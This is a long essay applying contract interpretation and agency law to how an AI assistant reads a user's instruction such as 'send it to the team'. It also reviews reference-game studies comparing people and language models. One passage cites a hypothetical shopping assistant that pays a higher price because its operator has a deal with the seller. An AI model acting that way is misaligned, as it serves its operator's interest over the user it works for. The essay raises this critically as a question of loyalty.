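Some American scholars would make a private meaning harder to prove than either the Restatement or the English courts do. In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), Schwartz and Scott distinguish which language the parties wrote in from what their words mean in that language, two questions that judges often treat as one. They call the language that people generally use with each other "majority talk" and the language of a trade, or of just two parties, "party talk". The same word can be clear in both but have a different meaning in each.

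Their example is *In re Soper's Estate*, a 1935 Minnesota case. A man had deserted his wife without divorcing her and was living with another woman. He made a contract that disposed of part of his estate on his death and referred to his "wife". The contract used the word to mean the woman he lived with, although most people would have used it for the woman he had legally married.

Schwartz and Scott also discuss *Hunt Foods v. Doliner*, a 1966 New York case. Doliner had given Hunt Foods a written option to buy all the stock in his company at a stated price by a stated date. Schwartz and Scott describe the option as "unconditional" in its terms, although the parties meant it to be conditional. The court allowed Doliner to testify to what the parties had agreed, which Schwartz and Scott interpret as permission to write in a private language. One could also read the case as being about a condition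 the parties left out of the document, which is not quite the same as a word with an unusual meaning.

Schwartz and Scott would change the linguistic default, the presumption about which language a text is written in, so that courts presume majority talk unless the contract itself says otherwise. To decide the question, a judge would look only at the contract, an account of what the parties did or failed to do under it, an English dictionary and the judge's own understanding of the world. This would exclude practice under earlier agreements, and therefore any course of dealing. The UCC has the opposite default. Its official comments assume that the parties took their previous dealings for granted when they wrote the document, unless they carefully negated them.

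One argument for the change concerns parties who regret a bad bargain. Because there are many possible private languages and only one majority language, a party who signed an ordinary contract can easily invent a private sense that would release it, for example by claiming that in its dealings with the other side a stated quantity was only an estimate. A party whose contract really is in a private language can seldom escape by insisting on the ordinary meaning, because that meaning would have to differ from the private one and also favour that party.

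The paper also argues that a court makes a worse kind of error by choosing the wrong language than by misjudging a vague word. If a contract calls for "red" goods, one court may accept a slightly darker shade than the parties intended and another a slightly lighter one. Over many contracts, these errors roughly cancel out. But if a party wrongly persuades the court that "red" meant "green", the court will look for the right shade of green, and averaging over many contracts won't correct that error.

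Litigation costs also affect what people are willing to write. Schwartz and Scott imagine a complex contract that would produce a gain of $15 and cost $5 to write, and a simple one that would produce $8 and cost $1. The complex contract has a 0.3 probability of leading to a dispute over interpretation, at a cost of *t*, and the simple one never does. The expected net return on the complex contract is

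0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × (15 − *t*) − 5 = 10 − 0.3*t*

and the return on the simple one is 7. The parties will choose the simple contract whenever *t* is above $10. If a full trial costs $12, the complex contract is worth only $6.40. If courts could settle the matter on the documents for half that cost, it would be worth $8.20 and the parties would choose it. The example shows how costly proof could discourage a useful contract, though the result depends on the numbers chosen.

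Contextualists, who want judges to consider a wide range of evidence, reply that a court should enforce the agreement the parties actually made. Their best-known statement is by Roger Traynor, California's chief justice, in the 1968 steam turbine case from which Klass takes his "injury to property" example. Traynor wrote that a contract's words may seem clear to a judge even when the parties used them to mean something else, so the judge should give at least preliminary consideration to all credible evidence of what the parties intended. Schwartz and Scott answer that the law already requires some contracts to be in writing, and nobody considers this a serious interference with the parties' freedom. They argue that requiring parties to use ordinary English, or to say when they are not using it, would be no worse.

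Jody Kraus and Steven Walt object that firms would have to pay for translating their private terms into ordinary English. Schwartz and Scott think a single sentence would usually be enough. Builders who write "two-by-four" for timber smaller than two inches by four could state that the customs of the construction industry govern all measurements, and the delivery date and the price would keep their ordinary meanings.

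In *Contract Interpretation Redux* (2010), a reply to their critics, Schwartz and Scott concede that a court that sees more evidence is more likely to interpret a contract accurately. They deny only that the extra accuracy is always worth its cost. They also report a survey in which 38 American states followed the textualist approach, which relies mainly on the document, and nine followed the contextualist approach. Cunningham compared this survey with Corbin's treatise and found that the two put some states, including Illinois and Nevada, on opposite sides. He thinks this is mainly because the decisions are untidy, so the count is weak evidence of what courts generally do.

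Schwartz and Scott limit their theory to contracts between firms, such as partnerships and companies with at least five employees, which can be expected to know how to write a contract. Their reply to Kraus and Walt depends on that limit, because a firm can opt out of ordinary language only if it knows, when it signs, that it is using another kind. A user who types "send it to the team" has no lawyer and may never have noticed that the phrase has come to mean three particular people.

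### Predictability

Lord Hoffmann gives predictability as a reason for caution about any inference from background. He argues that people agree more readily about the conventional meaning of words than about what a history of dealings implies, and that they make plans based on how a court would read their documents, so planning becomes harder the more a court relies on background. As an example of disagreement about background, he mentions a case in which a New Zealand judge thought the negotiations were valuable evidence and the Privy Council, on appeal, thought they were worthless.

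The first premise holds for an assistant when the words have a settled ordinary meaning. If a user writes "delete the 2024 invoices", almost everyone would agree on what to delete. The premise fails for "the team" because the assistant cannot interpret that phrase without background, and the company directory is as much background as the eleven messages are.

The second premise may even support the private meaning. Someone who has used the same phrase eleven times with the same result will plan on getting that result again. If the assistant switched to the list of forty the twelfth time because the directory seemed more official, it would surprise the person who gave the instruction, even though it was following a public source.

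One version of Lord Hoffmann's worry does apply, however. An assistant that searches its memory selectively may find the relevant entry on Monday and miss it on Thursday. The same words would then go to three people on Monday and forty on Thursday, and the user could not tell which to expect. The unpredictability here comes from unreliable access to the background. Excluding the background would remove it, but so would ensuring that the assistant has the entry on a phrase's meaning whenever the user types that phrase.

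### The cost of proof

In a lawsuit, someone has to find the old correspondence, everyone involved has to read it, and lawyers have to take statements from the people who were present. Witnesses may disagree about what was said. Lord Hoffmann quotes a judge of 1604 who distrusted "the uncertain testimony of slippery memory". He adds that once a type of evidence might be admissible, lawyers will look for it in every case, and that negotiators may start writing letters for a future judge to read. Critics reply that the rule against using negotiations as evidence saves little, because the parties usually produce the same letters anyway to support a claim for rectification.

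Most of these premises are weaker for an assistant that has kept complete logs. The eleven instructions are in writing, with their dates and recipients, and software can retrieve them quickly, so nobody has to rely on memory. The user wrote them to get documents sent and had no reason to slant them for a later dispute. If the user complains after the twelfth message that "the team" never meant forty people, the logs can show whether that is true. This largely removes the worry about invented private languages.

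This saving depends on the logs surviving. A memory entry that outlasts the conversations behind it has the same weakness as the old judge's witness, because nobody can check the conclusion it records. Even when the logs survive, a court investigates only disputed words, whereas an assistant has to interpret every instruction as it arrives and cannot search months of history for each word. Most words in most instructions have their ordinary meanings, so the builders' example suggests that the assistant could keep a short list of expressions that may not and check the history only for those.

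### Readers who do not know the history

The trial judge in *Chartbrook* thought that the most powerful argument against using negotiations was fairness to third parties. Someone who takes over a contract, or lends money secured on it, has read the text but was not there for the negotiations. If the words have a private meaning, the newcomer may have paid for something the contract doesn't provide. The argument assumes that outsiders rely on the text, that they cannot discover the history, and that the law should protect them rather than the original parties when it cannot protect both.

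Lord Hoffmann accepted that this argument had some force but did not think it decisive, because any use of background exposes outsiders to the same risk. The law ordinarily treats a contract as addressed to the parties alone, so a newcomer must ask about its background or risk misreading it. Courts are stricter about using background when a document has a wider audience. A company's articles of association, the rules by which it is run, are on a public register, so the Court of Appeal refused to interpret one company's articles using facts that only the original signatories knew. In another case, the House of Lords identified the carrier from the front of a shipping document alone, because the bankers who handle such documents could not be expected to read the small print on the back.

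This approach transfers well to an assistant, because one can ask who is meant to read a given instruction. "Send it to the team", typed into a private chat, is addressed only to the assistant. Nobody else is relying on the words, so the user's own meaning can safely govern them. The same sentence in standing instructions for a whole department is more like the articles of association. A colleague who reads it there cannot see the eleven messages and is entitled to read it as the department would.

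A private meaning can also be lost when an instruction is passed on. Suppose the assistant forwards "send it to the team" to a second assistant that handles the company's email but has no record of the user's earlier chats. The second assistant finds the list called "Team" in the directory and sends the draft to forty people. The first assistant interpreted the phrase correctly and the second read it sensibly, but the first forwarded it without the history that gave it its private meaning. A colleague covering for the user during a holiday could make the same mistake.

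If the assistant did send the draft to the three colleagues, a reviewer a year later may find an instruction to tell "the team", a directory in which "Team" has forty members, and a message that went to three. Without the earlier conversations, this looks like a failure to follow instructions. The reviewer could learn why from the full logs, but may not be allowed to read the user's private chats, or the user may have deleted them.

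The assistant can prevent both problems by writing out the three names whenever the instruction leaves the conversation, whether in a request to another assistant, a note to a colleague or a record of what it did. Like the reformation of Goode's deed, this puts what the two parties already agree they meant into words a stranger can safely rely on. Writing out the names cannot correct a wrong interpretation, but a colleague who sees three names where there should have been forty may notice the mistake.

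### Whether "the team" has an unconventional sense

On Lord Hoffmann's test, "the team" in the running example does not belong in a private dictionary. Three people who work together are a team in ordinary English, and so are forty. The example is therefore closer to *The Karen Oltmann* than to the case of the traders who used "buy" to mean "sell". It differs even from *The Karen Oltmann*, because "after" had two senses in that charter, whereas "team" has the same sense on both readings and only the group changes. Schwartz and Scott give a similar example of a seller who agrees to sell "one Ming vase" but owns four. Everyone knows what a Ming vase is, but it is hard to tell which one the parties had in mind.

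Holmes's objection doesn't apply, because the eleven messages don't give the phrase an uncommon meaning. A presumption in favour of ordinary language doesn't settle the matter either, since both readings are ordinary. Even Schwartz and Scott, who want courts to use as little outside evidence as possible, accept that a narrow range of evidence may not be enough in the case of the vase.

The English rule against using negotiations would not exclude the messages either. The telexes in *The Karen Oltmann* were part of the bargaining over the disputed clause, whereas the eleven messages are completed dealings from earlier months. The nearest equivalent to the telexes would be something the user wrote before settling on the twelfth instruction, such as "maybe the whole department should see this". Lord Wilberforce, whose reasoning Lord Hoffmann followed, thought negotiations unhelpful because the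 parties' positions keep changing until they reach agreement. A user's thinking aloud can be unreliable for the same reason, since the user may have dropped the idea about the department before giving the instruction. But the user and the assistant are not trying to gain an advantage over each other, and a remark made two minutes earlier is too useful to ignore.

The classification would change if "the team" had become a nickname for three particular people, so that it still included one of them after she moved to another project. In ordinary English, a person who leaves a team is no longer part of it. If nobody joined or left the project during the eight months, the eleven messages support the ordinary sense at least as well as the nickname.

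A clearer case of a private meaning would be a user who labels a document "final" when it is first ready for colleagues to comment on. To nearly everyone else, the word means that the time for comments is over. If the user asks the assistant to "send the final version to the client", the two meanings lead to different documents, and the ordinary one makes sense without any history. One odd use of "final" might be a slip, so the assistant would need to see more than one before setting the ordinary meaning aside. With "the team", the assistant only needs the history to choose between two groups that the phrase already fits, so fewer consistent uses should be enough.

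## Whose meaning prevails when user and assistant differ

Even with an established course of dealing, a user and an assistant can understand the same instruction differently. The user may say "the team" to mean three colleagues, while the assistant takes it to mean a list of forty people. When parties to a contract disagree like this, section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts determines whose meaning prevails by comparing what each party knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning.

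### The steps in section 201

People have reason to know a fact if they have information from which a reasonable person would infer it. A court that applies section 201, which Open Casebook reproduces, proceeds as follows:

1. If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, the term has that meaning.
2. If their meanings differed, and one party knew the other's meaning while the other was unaware of any difference, the unaware party's meaning prevails.
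3. If one party had reason to know the other's meaning, and the other had no reason to know of any difference, the meaning of the party with no reason to know prevails.
4. Otherwise neither party's meaning binds the other, and there may be no contract at all.

Suppose a café owner phones a bakery and orders "the usual", meaning 30 rolls, and the baker takes it to mean 50, the size of the last order. If the baker knew that the owner meant 30, and the owner did not know that the baker took it to mean 50, the order is for 30. This holds even if the owner could have guessed the baker's reading from last week's invoice, because the second step concerns actual knowledge, and a baker who knows about a misunderstanding cannot take advantage of a customer who was merely careless.

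Suppose the baker didn't know the owner meant 30, but had a note from Monday saying that the café was cutting back to 30. The order is still for 30, provided the owner had no reason to expect 50. There is no contract for either quantity if neither of them had reason to suspect the other's number, or if both had reason to know and neither noticed.

The third step is worded more strictly for the party who hopes to win. A party cannot win if it had reason to know of any different meaning, but it loses only if it had reason to know the other's particular meaning. If Monday's note said only that the café was changing its order, the baker, who had grounds to suspect a difference, could not hold the owner to 50. The owner could not hold the baker to 30 either, because the baker had no reason to know that number.

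All of this depends on what the parties knew when they made the agreement, so learning later what the other side meant does not change the result.

### Joyner v. Adams

*Joyner v. Adams*, the North Carolina dispute over whether a lot was "developed", shows how a court handles these steps when the evidence of knowledge is missing. A 1975 lease amendment suspended yearly rent increases for the developer, Adams. In return, he had to subdivide all the undeveloped land into lots, ready for separate leases, by 30 September 1980, or owe the increases retroactively. By that date he had built on every lot except one, which had water and sewer lines and finished roads but no building. The owner, Joyner, sued for the extra rent.

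The trial judge found that the two had meant different things by the clause. He nevertheless awarded Joyner $93,695.75, reasoning that Adams had drafted the clause and a court should read an ambiguity against the drafter. In 1987 the Court of Appeals accepted the finding but rejected the award, because courts usually apply the rule against drafters to a party with more bargaining power, and only where the record shows that one side chose the words. Joyner and Adams both knew the property business and had gone over the clause closely during long negotiations.

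The trial judge had made no finding on whether either party knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. The appeal judges thought this question essential in almost every case where the parties' meanings differ. They sent the case back because it was a question of fact. Joyner would win only if Adams knew or had reason to know her meaning and she neither knew nor had reason to know his.

In the sequel, *Joyner v. Adams* (1990), the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the trial court's finding that neither side had reason to know what the other meant, so Joyner recovered nothing. At trial she had given two versions of her own meaning, one requiring finished buildings and the other requiring tenants in them as well. She had negotiated through her husband and several accountants, and the record did not show that any of them had told Adams what she meant. They had proposed wording about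 completed buildings, but Adams flatly refused it, and nobody told him that she objected. The appeal judges needed only some competent evidence to uphold the finding, so another trial judge might have decided the other way on the same record.

The court also adopted a test from Corbin's treatise, under which the standard is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known, not what "a reasonable college professor" or an English speaker in some other setting would have known. Applying this test to an assistant requires knowing what its software had put into the prompt, and applying it to the user requires knowing what the product had displayed and the user's earlier experience with it.

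### When the memory entry is in the prompt

Suppose that by "the team" the user means the three colleagues, and the prompt contains an entry recording this. If the assistant reads the phrase the same way, the two share a meaning and the directory makes no difference. If the assistant chooses the list of forty instead, the user's meaning prevails. The entry gave the assistant reason to know what the user meant, and a user who has seen eleven messages go to the same three people had no reason to expect a change.

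If an entry records only a habit, such as "often shares drafts with" the three, the assistant is more like the baker with the incomplete note. It has grounds to suspect that "the team" may be smaller than the directory's list, but the entry doesn't connect the phrase with the names. Under section 201, the assistant could not hold the user to the list of forty, though the user might not be able to hold the assistant to the three.

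If the screen displays "To: Team (40 people)" before the file goes out, the user has reason to know how the assistant has read the phrase. If the full entry was also in the prompt, each side had reason to know the other's meaning, and neither meaning prevails.

### When the user has switched memory off

A user may turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that doesn't draw on it, and then type "send it to the team" out of habit. The assistant finds a forty-member list called "Team" in the directory and nothing to suggest another meaning. An older contracts treatise, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Actual Intention As Affecting Construction*, covers a similar case. If someone uses a technical term with reason to believe that the other party will take it in its non-technical sense, a court gives it that sense. The user here likewise has reason to know that the assistant will read the words as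 a newcomer would, so Section 201 favours the "Team" list.

This result is harsh if the document is a confidential draft, and it holds only if the user understood the switch. A user might think that a temporary chat leaves no record but can still use earlier ones, or an administrator might have turned memory off for the whole company. In either case, the user had no reason to expect the assistant's reading, so neither meaning would prevail.

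The result also holds only if nothing else in the conversation suggests a private meaning. The phrase "the usual team" would make a careful reader doubt the directory, and a draft with margin comments from the same three people might too. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured how much readers can work out from surrounding text. They hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict them from the rest of the document. The models were right 88 percent of the time and practising lawyers 59 percent. The models' accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the parties had agreed on something unusual for their kind of deal.

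A private meaning is also an unusual choice, and a short chat contains much less evidence of meaning than a contract. The lower figure is therefore the better guide, and even that may be too high for "the team". But the experiment suggests that a model can sometimes infer from a document what a human reader would miss. If the draft points to the three colleagues, the assistant may have reason to know the user's meaning even with memory switched off.

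### When the entry is stored but not retrieved

In this version, memory is on and the entry about the three colleagues is stored, but the search doesn't find it. The model receives only the directory and picks the list of forty. Whether the assistant had reason to know the user's meaning depends on whether a stored entry counts as information it had.

One argument for counting the stored entry is that the user did everything one could ask to make the meaning known. Joyner lost because her meaning never reached Adams, but this user's meaning did reach the assistant, whose own software then failed to retrieve it. The entry may even be visible in the user's settings, where it appears to be in use. Schulze, the apple powder buyer, likewise had notice of forms that perhaps nobody there had read. If a failed search excused the assistant, a developer could reduce what its product had reason to know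 by making the search worse.

On the other hand, a party has reason to know only what it can infer, and a model cannot infer anything from text that is not in its prompt. Corbin's reasonable person is someone in a particular position, who would forget things. Counting every stored word would hold the assistant to a standard that no human reader of the same archive could meet. It would also encourage developers to put the whole memory into every prompt, despite the misuse that Pulipaka and colleagues found.

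Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI system acting for a user "knows" or "should know". Part of the difficulty is that researchers cannot yet reliably find out what information a model has retained from its training. A memory entry avoids that difficulty because anyone with access to the logs can read the entry and check whether the software added it to the prompt. Someone must still choose where to set the standard for knowledge.

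An assistant could reasonably be said to have reason to know what a competent search would have found. A speaker who says "the team" expects the listener to recognise a particular group, so the phrase itself is a cue to look for one. If the entry listing the group's names contains the words "the team" and the assistant never searched for that phrase, it had reason to know whom the user meant. It had no reason to know if the software had filed the names under "works closely with" and a sensible search would have missed them.

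If the entry counts, the user's meaning prevails. If it doesn't, neither meaning prevails, because neither side had reason to know the other's. The list of forty does not prevail in either case, because the user had no reason to expect the search to fail.

### When the user has gone back to the ordinary sense

Suppose the twelfth document is a notice of office closing dates, and the user now uses "the team" to mean everyone on the list but doesn't say so. The assistant follows the entry in its prompt and sends the notice to the three colleagues.

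The user is free to depart from the earlier pattern, but section 201 still applies if the two meanings differ. If the user has watched eleven messages go to three people, the assistant's reading prevails for the twelfth. The user has reason to know that this message will go to them too, and the assistant has no reason to suspect that the user means something else.

If the user never saw the recipients, they may not have known that the assistant had formed any view about the phrase. Neither side then had reason to know the other's meaning, so neither meaning prevails. The result is the same if the notice begins "Dear all" and tells every department when to leave the building, because the assistant then had reason to know that the user meant more than three people, and the user had reason to know what the assistant usually did.

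### An instruction is not a bargain

Section 201 can therefore favour the assistant's reading over the user's after a silent change of meaning, as it can when the user has switched memory off. In a contract, this result protects someone like the baker, who reasonably understood 50 and has bought flour and paid staff to bake 50 rolls. The 1990 opinion in *Joyner* quotes Corbin's view that one of the chief purposes of contract law is to fulfil the expectations people reasonably form from each other's expressions of agreement.

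An assistant has no such expectation. It has given nothing in exchange for the old meaning, and it loses nothing if the user wants the notice to go to forty people. If the user sees the three names in time and types "no, everyone", it would make no sense to hold the user to those three because the assistant's understanding was reasonable.

Past dealings in the contract cases could also bind a party to terms it no longer wanted. Schulze had to arbitrate, and Shell had to pay for refusing to honour its old asphalt price. The eleven messages are evidence of what the user probably wants now, but they don't bind the user or give the assistant a right to continue as before.

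Past exchanges don't give the user a right to a phrase's old meaning. Suppose the user wants the closing dates to go to everyone, and the assistant overlooks the past pattern of sending to only three people and sends them to all forty on the list. The user got what they asked for and cannot complain that earlier practice promised them three recipients. A user has grounds for complaint when the assistant ignores what they wanted on that occasion, even though they had given it good reason to know.

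Because past usage is evidence of meaning, not an entitlement that lasts until its holder gives it up, better evidence can displace it. The words "Dear all" at the top of a notice may outweigh eleven earlier messages, even though they do not expressly change anything.

Section 201's comparison of what each side had reason to know is a fair way to think about who should bear a loss after the damage is done. If the user loses a client because of a misdirected draft, for example, the company behind the assistant may want to protect itself by arguing that the user had switched memory off and should have foreseen the result. But the comparison is no reason for an assistant to act on a reading that it suspects the user doesn't want.

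### How an agent reads instructions

Agency law is a closer model, because it concerns people who act on someone else's instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. The relationship arises when the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants it done.

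Section 2.02(2), which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, explains when an agent's reading of an instruction is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the agent's position would. The context includes any circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's fiduciary duty to the principal.

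This rule resembles section 201 in putting a known meaning first and a reasonable one second, but the agent has no meaning of its own to set against the principal's. A contract court also considers what the parties knew when they made the agreement, while section 2.02(1) depends on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. For a twelfth instruction, that means what the assistant reasonably understands when deciding how to act on it, including anything it has learned since the eleventh.

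Agents often have to choose how to carry out an instruction. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, without saying how. The assistant pays $150 for one courier when others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do so, given the urgency and the lack of direction. DeMott (2014), in a passage that Kolt quotes from *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, points out that a principal may leave such choices open on purpose because the agent may be better placed to decide when the time comes.

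Interpreting "the team" calls for less discretion than choosing a courier. The employer would have been satisfied with any of the three couriers, but the user already has particular recipients in mind and isn't asking the assistant to choose them. Kolt quotes a comment on section 2.02 that fits this task well, requiring the agent to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done".

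### Earlier dealings between principal and agent

An agent may draw that inference partly from what the principal has accepted before. In *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, a 1990 Kentucky case, a church regularly hired a painter named Bill Hogan. According to Quimbee's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, the church had routinely let him hire his brother Sam as a helper, and nobody mentioned a helper when it hired Bill again in 1986. The church had decided that any helper this time should be Gary Petty, but Wiki Law School's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* reports that it did not tell Bill. When Bill later asked about a helper, a church elder mentioned Petty as a possibility but did not require Bill to use him. Bill hired Sam, who fell and broke his arm after half an hour's work.

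Sam claimed workers' compensation from the church, and the court held that Bill had implied authority to hire him. Casebriefs' *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* lists the agent's previous work for the principal as a major factor in proving such authority. The church had changed its mind without telling Bill, much like the user who goes back to the ordinary sense of "the team", and Bill reasonably followed the old practice. But he had no right to that practice, and if the elder had told him to hire Petty, the earlier jobs with Sam would not have authorized him to hire Sam again.

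The past occasions also need to resemble the new one. In *Austin Western Road Machinery Co. v. Grant County* (1924), an Arkansas court found that a man named McCool had implied authority to act for a company because of the number of county warrants, or orders for payment, the company had let him collect for it. The court followed a rule from Wigmore's treatise on evidence that the instances must be numerous enough, and the conditions similar enough, to indicate a system or plan of acting that way. If all eleven of the user's messages carried project drafts, they are good evidence about a twelfth draft and weaker evidence about a notice of office closing dates.

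Agency law also improves the result when memory is off. Under section 201, the list of forty could prevail against a user who knew that the assistant had no history. Section 2.02(2) makes the agent's loyalty part of the context for interpreting the instruction. A loyal employee with a confidential draft and two possible groups of recipients would not choose the larger group merely because it was the only one in the directory. If the entry is stored but the search missed it, the earlier difficulty remains, because someone still has to decide whether the assistant has "notice" of what is in its memory.

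Desai and Riedl warn against applying these rules directly to AI systems, which they regard as tools. A person agrees to become an agent and can be sued for disobeying, but neither is true of software. They use agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and look to engineering for ways to do both. An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), adds that the company running the system may have interests of its own. Its example is a shopping assistant that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company has a deal with the second seller. Loyalty also matters when an assistant interprets a user's words. A document-sharing service that gains a new user with every recipient would have a reason to prefer the list of forty.

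### Changing the instruction, and asking about it

A party to a contract normally cannot change an agreed meaning alone, but a principal can change an instruction at any time. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement of Agency, a principal may withdraw an agent's authority despite any agreement between them, effective when the agent has notice. Section 8.09 requires the agent to follow all lawful instructions. So even a user who once told the assistant to remember that "the team" means these three people can later type "from now on, the team is everyone on the list", and the new meaning applies at once, without the assistant's agreement.

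The notice requirement protects an agent who follows the old instruction before hearing of the change, but not one who ignores obvious signs. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. If the directory shows that one of the three colleagues now works for a competitor, the assistant should stop sending her confidential drafts, even if the user has not told it to.

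Section 201 might leave two parties with no contract, but an agent still has a principal to serve and can ask what the principal wants. Kolt notes that an agent may sometimes have a duty to seek clarification, and that the agent and principal therefore work out the agent's authority as they go along. He also discusses a proposal to train AI systems to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

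Questions take up the user's time, so an assistant can't ask about every phrase. But if memory is off, the attached draft is confidential and the assistant's only guide to the recipients is a forty-person list, a loyal agent would ask, "Everyone on the Team list, or a smaller group?" If the user answers with three names, the assistant no longer has to infer who was meant from the directory or the history.

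## Whether people and language models form shared vocabularies

A course of dealing presupposes a common basis of understanding, which a court infers from the parties' conduct. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people build such a basis in conversation, and computer scientists have more recently run the same experiments on language models. The results help to explain whether an assistant's correct reading of "the team" proves that it and the user have come to understand each other, or only that the assistant has found a note of what the phrase means.

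### The repeated reference game

In a repeated reference game, two players talk repeatedly about the same odd shapes. The shapes have no standard names, so the players have to invent some. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran a classic version with eight pairs of Stanford students. A screen separated the two students in each pair, and each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, figures made from seven simple pieces. One student, the director, described the cards one at a time in a target order, and the other, the matcher, tried to put her own cards in that order. Each pair played six times, with a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

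One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth trial, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". Across all eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The players were still accurate, misplacing only 2 percent of the cards.

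By the sixth trial, directors also had a settled name for each figure and used it however many cards were left. On the first trial, they used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive card, partly because fewer cards remained to confuse the matcher. On the sixth, the drop was only 0.4 words per card. If directors had only been giving enough information to rule out the remaining cards, the drop should have stayed the same.

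Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this as a process of presentation and acceptance. The speaker offers a description, and the listener accepts it by saying "okay" or letting the conversation move on. If she doesn't accept it, they repair it together until she does. On the first trial, 18 percent of placements needed only one description and one acceptance, compared with 84 percent on the sixth.

Letting the conversation move on works much like acquiescence in contract law and can mislead in the same way. It signals that the listener believes she has understood, but she may be wrong. The students discovered their mistakes because the experimenters compared the two orders after every trial. A user who sees only "Sent to the team" has no such check.

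### What happens when a partner breaks a pact

Brennan and Clark (1996) used the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between two speakers to see an object in a particular way. In one of their studies, people in different conversations had a 10 percent chance of choosing the same term for the same common object. Within a conversation, partners tended to stick to one term. Speakers who had said "collie" because two dogs were in view often kept saying it when "dog" would have been enough. But speakers who had been saying "shoe" switched to "penny loafer" when more than one shoe appeared.

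Neither result is strong evidence of an agreement. People often give more detail than they need, which could explain "collie", and "shoe" no longer identified a single object once there were several shoes. A better test is whether it matters who is speaking. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) had a speaker and a listener settle on a name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a newcomer referred to it by the old name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe". Listeners were slower to find the object when their original partner switched to the new name than when it was used by a newcomer, who had no agreement with them.

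One explanation is that listeners expect a partner who stops using an agreed name to mean something else. The same expectation would help an assistant. If a user who has written "the team" eleven times to mean three colleagues now writes "the whole group", the change of wording is a reason to doubt that the user still means those three.

However, people don't always keep track of who agreed to what. In other experiments, listeners followed an established name even when they knew the current speaker hadn't helped establish it. They seem to have used whatever meaning was available in memory, much as an assistant does when it retrieves a memory entry.

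### People and models in the same game

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, compared three kinds of pairs: two people, a person and GPT-5 (an OpenAI model released in 2025), and two copies of GPT-5. They call a "convention" what Brennan and Clark call a pact. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, each covering the same ten tangrams. The players took turns as director and learned after each round whether the matcher had chosen correctly. The researchers kept data from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine.

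| Pair | Correct choices, first block | Correct choices, last block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% (by the fourth block) | 56 |

The human pairs had started at 20 words per description and the GPT-5 pairs at 58, so the models became almost perfectly accurate without becoming noticeably briefer. Jones and colleagues also measured how far each description of a figure repeated the wording of the one before:

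overlap = (number of words in both descriptions) / (number of words in either)

For example, "the ice skater" and "the ice skater with two arms" share three of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.5. Over the game, the overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs. Mixed pairs started at the same level but reached only 0.3. GPT-5 pairs repeated themselves the most, ending with about twice the overlap of human pairs.

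Mixed pairs had trouble partly because the partners described the figures differently. About 68 percent of the descriptions in human pairs were analogies such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 percent in GPT-5 pairs, which mostly described geometry or combined geometry with analogy. People in mixed pairs often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 directed another copy of itself, it repeated its last description more closely if that description had worked, but the last description's success made no significant difference when it directed a person.

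In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Its messages in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved somewhat. But mixed pairs still made more mistakes than human pairs, and the partners' wording overlapped less. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions.

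If that is right, the result may be less discouraging for a term like "the team". A user and an assistant can easily agree on who three named colleagues are, whereas two players may see different things in a tangram. The result is more worrying for instructions such as "make it punchier", because a user and a model may have different ideas of what makes prose punchy, and repeating the word won't resolve the difference.

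### Invented partners

The GPT-5 pairs may have succeeded because two copies of the same model already use the same words, rather than because they adapted to each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this by creating invented pairs, matching a round from one pair's game with a round from another pair's game about the same shape and at a similar stage. Both players had described the shape before, but never to each other. If shared wording comes from shared history, it should largely disappear in these invented pairs.

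Wang and colleagues compared real pairs with invented ones, using 45 pairs of GPT-5 players and recordings of 42 human pairs. They counted how many turns contained at least one expression that both players used. In real human pairs, about one turn in five did, and the odds were nearly seven times higher than in invented human pairs. For GPT-5, the share was 97.9% with real partners and 98.2% with invented ones. The researchers conclude that the models coordinated without forming pacts.

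The measure was poorly suited to finding a pact between models, though. A GPT-5 turn averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about 7 for a human turn. Two GPT-5 players describing the same shape at that length will almost always have some expression in common, so shared history could hardly raise the figure further. A second measure, which tracked how much shared wording the players used over the game, did find a modest gap between real and invented GPT-5 pairs. The GPT-5 players also had less practice. Their games stopped as soon as a player gave away the target's identifying label, so each piece came up only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 in the human games.

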